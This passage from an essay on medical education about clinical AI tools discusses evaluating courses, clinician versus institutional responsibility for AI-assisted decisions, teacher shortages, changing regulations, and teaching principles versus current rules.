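A school could run a much better test at little extra cost. San Antonio, for example, could randomly assign half of its 236 students to take the session in autumn and the other half in spring. Between the two sessions, all the students would work through the same cases, some of which would include wrong advice from an AI tool. If 50% of the untaught students caught the errors, a comparison of this size could reliably detect an improvement to about 68% among those already taught. Every student would still get the teaching, and the school could repeat the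 test on the wards a year later.

### Is the clinician responsible for every decision?

One of San Antonio's five objectives is for students to recognise that "clinicians are responsible for all patient care decisions". Morales-Cevallos and colleagues likewise describe the physician as "the ultimate arbiter of algorithmic output". Teachers like this message because it is short and discourages students from relying on software instead of their own reasoning.

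It is only partly right as a statement of US law. Doctors can't blame software for their own negligence, but they are not liable for every decision that turns out badly, and hospitals and manufacturers can be liable too. Clinicians also don't make some of the decisions that shape a patient's care. The radiologist in the missed-bleed example didn't choose the tool, set its threshold or cut the night staff. In Utah's prescription trial, there may be no clinician making the decision.

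The ethical case for the message is stronger. Patients need a person who will explain a decision and answer for it, and a doctor who signs a report without thinking has failed them even if the report is correct. This responsibility is part of being a professional, but it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither know nor control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A course that teaches only the doctor's responsibility prepares students to take that blame.

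In the Chinese experiment described in the last section, telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, but a reminder at the moment they disagreed with the AI improved it. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a well-timed prompt helps more than a general statement about responsibility.

The slogan may also do some harm, because students who believe that every error is theirs alone will see a faulty tool's misses as their own failures and have less reason to report it. Tsuei (2026), in *AI Competency*, suggests that fear of liability could be useful, because it could push doctors to examine tools carefully and demand better performance data from vendors. That would help where doctors choose their own tools, but a resident who uses whatever the hospital has installed has little bargaining power.

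A more accurate version, which takes a little longer to teach, would be that clinicians are responsible for their own judgement, including how far they rely on software, and that hospitals and manufacturers are responsible for their own choices.

**Example – Using the missed bleed in class**

A teacher describes the man whose unflagged scan waited 90 minutes and asks who was responsible. Students who have learned the slogan name the radiologist. The teacher then asks them to list every decision that affected the wait and who made it, and the list soon includes the manufacturer and the hospital. Finally, the teacher adds that the request form mentioned blood thinners, which gave the radiologist a reason to open the scan early. The students have to explain why this changes their answer.

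### Timetables, teachers and changing rules

Medical schools have few free hours, so Chicago added AI to cases that students already studied, such as an allergy warning in a case about a football injury, and kept stand-alone sessions to 50 minutes. This makes AI part of ordinary medicine, but short sessions suit definitions better than legal problems, which take time to argue through. Short courses were already common. *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology* (Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert, 2021) looked at 100 programmes from 2019 and 2020 and found that 80% were brief sessions that were not part of a longer course.

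Radiology residents will use more of these devices than almost anyone. In one US survey, 83% of residents agreed that their residency should include AI education, but few programmes provide it, according to *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*.

Qualified teachers are also scarce. Gaur and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of medical teachers agreed that AI could improve medical education but only 12% called themselves very familiar with it. Einstein trained its facilitators for 45 minutes on the day, and student ratings suggest that they ran good discussions. That is enough training to lead a conversation about fairness, but probably not to answer a student who asks whether someone can sue over a De Novo device. The Massachusetts course on liability lists three speakers, all doctors without law degrees. Ten of Einstein's 22 facilitators came from other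 fields, including law and nursing, and a school that wants to teach liability could recruit in the same way.

The rules also change faster than the courses. In 2026, the FDA rewrote its decision support guidance, HHS dropped disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the EU postponed its high-risk duties for devices, and ONC abolished the model card. The Massachusetts Medical Society recorded its course in March, before the last three of these changes. It plans to offer the course until May 2029 and lists no review date, so a doctor could pass the test in 2029 by learning the law as it stood three years earlier.

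Tsuei asks whether schools should update AI competencies at fixed intervals or when something important changes. For legal content, updating when something changes is better, because a rule can change the week after an annual review. But someone has to watch for changes, and few schools have a person with that job.

### Lasting principles or current rules

Fernandes and colleagues chose broad ideas such as privacy, autonomy and bias because they expect them to stay relevant as the technology changes. A first-year student will not practise independently for most of a decade, and most of today's deadlines and thresholds may have changed by then. Students can also apply principles to any device in any country, such as the principle that a flag for a bleed is less likely to be correct in a clinic where bleeds are rare. If they understand intended use, they can ask the right question about a product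 that does not exist yet.

But clinicians often can't work out what to do from a principle alone. Knowing that transparency matters isn't enough to work out that a clinician's review can remove the duty to disclose in California but not in Texas, and the duty to avoid harm doesn't imply a deadline of ten working days. Principles also aren't always easier to learn, as the San Antonio quiz question on transparency showed.

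Medical schools can teach the principles, using one or two current rules as worked examples and telling students that the details will change. Hospitals are better placed to teach current rules, because they know which devices they have installed and which state's law applies. Doctors also seem to prefer learning at work. When the AMA asked 1,262 physicians how they would like to receive AI training, 49% chose training on their electronic record system and 46% chose learning on the job, compared with 23% for formal education and 14% for training from the AI companies.

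For the brain-bleed tool, the hospital's part could be as small as keeping a dated page beside the worklist. On it, the hospital could list the tool's clearance for adults only, the share of its flags that have been right at this hospital, the version running, whom to call if it behaves oddly, and which events to report. A new resident could read the page in two minutes, and the hospital could update it the same day a rule or the software changed.
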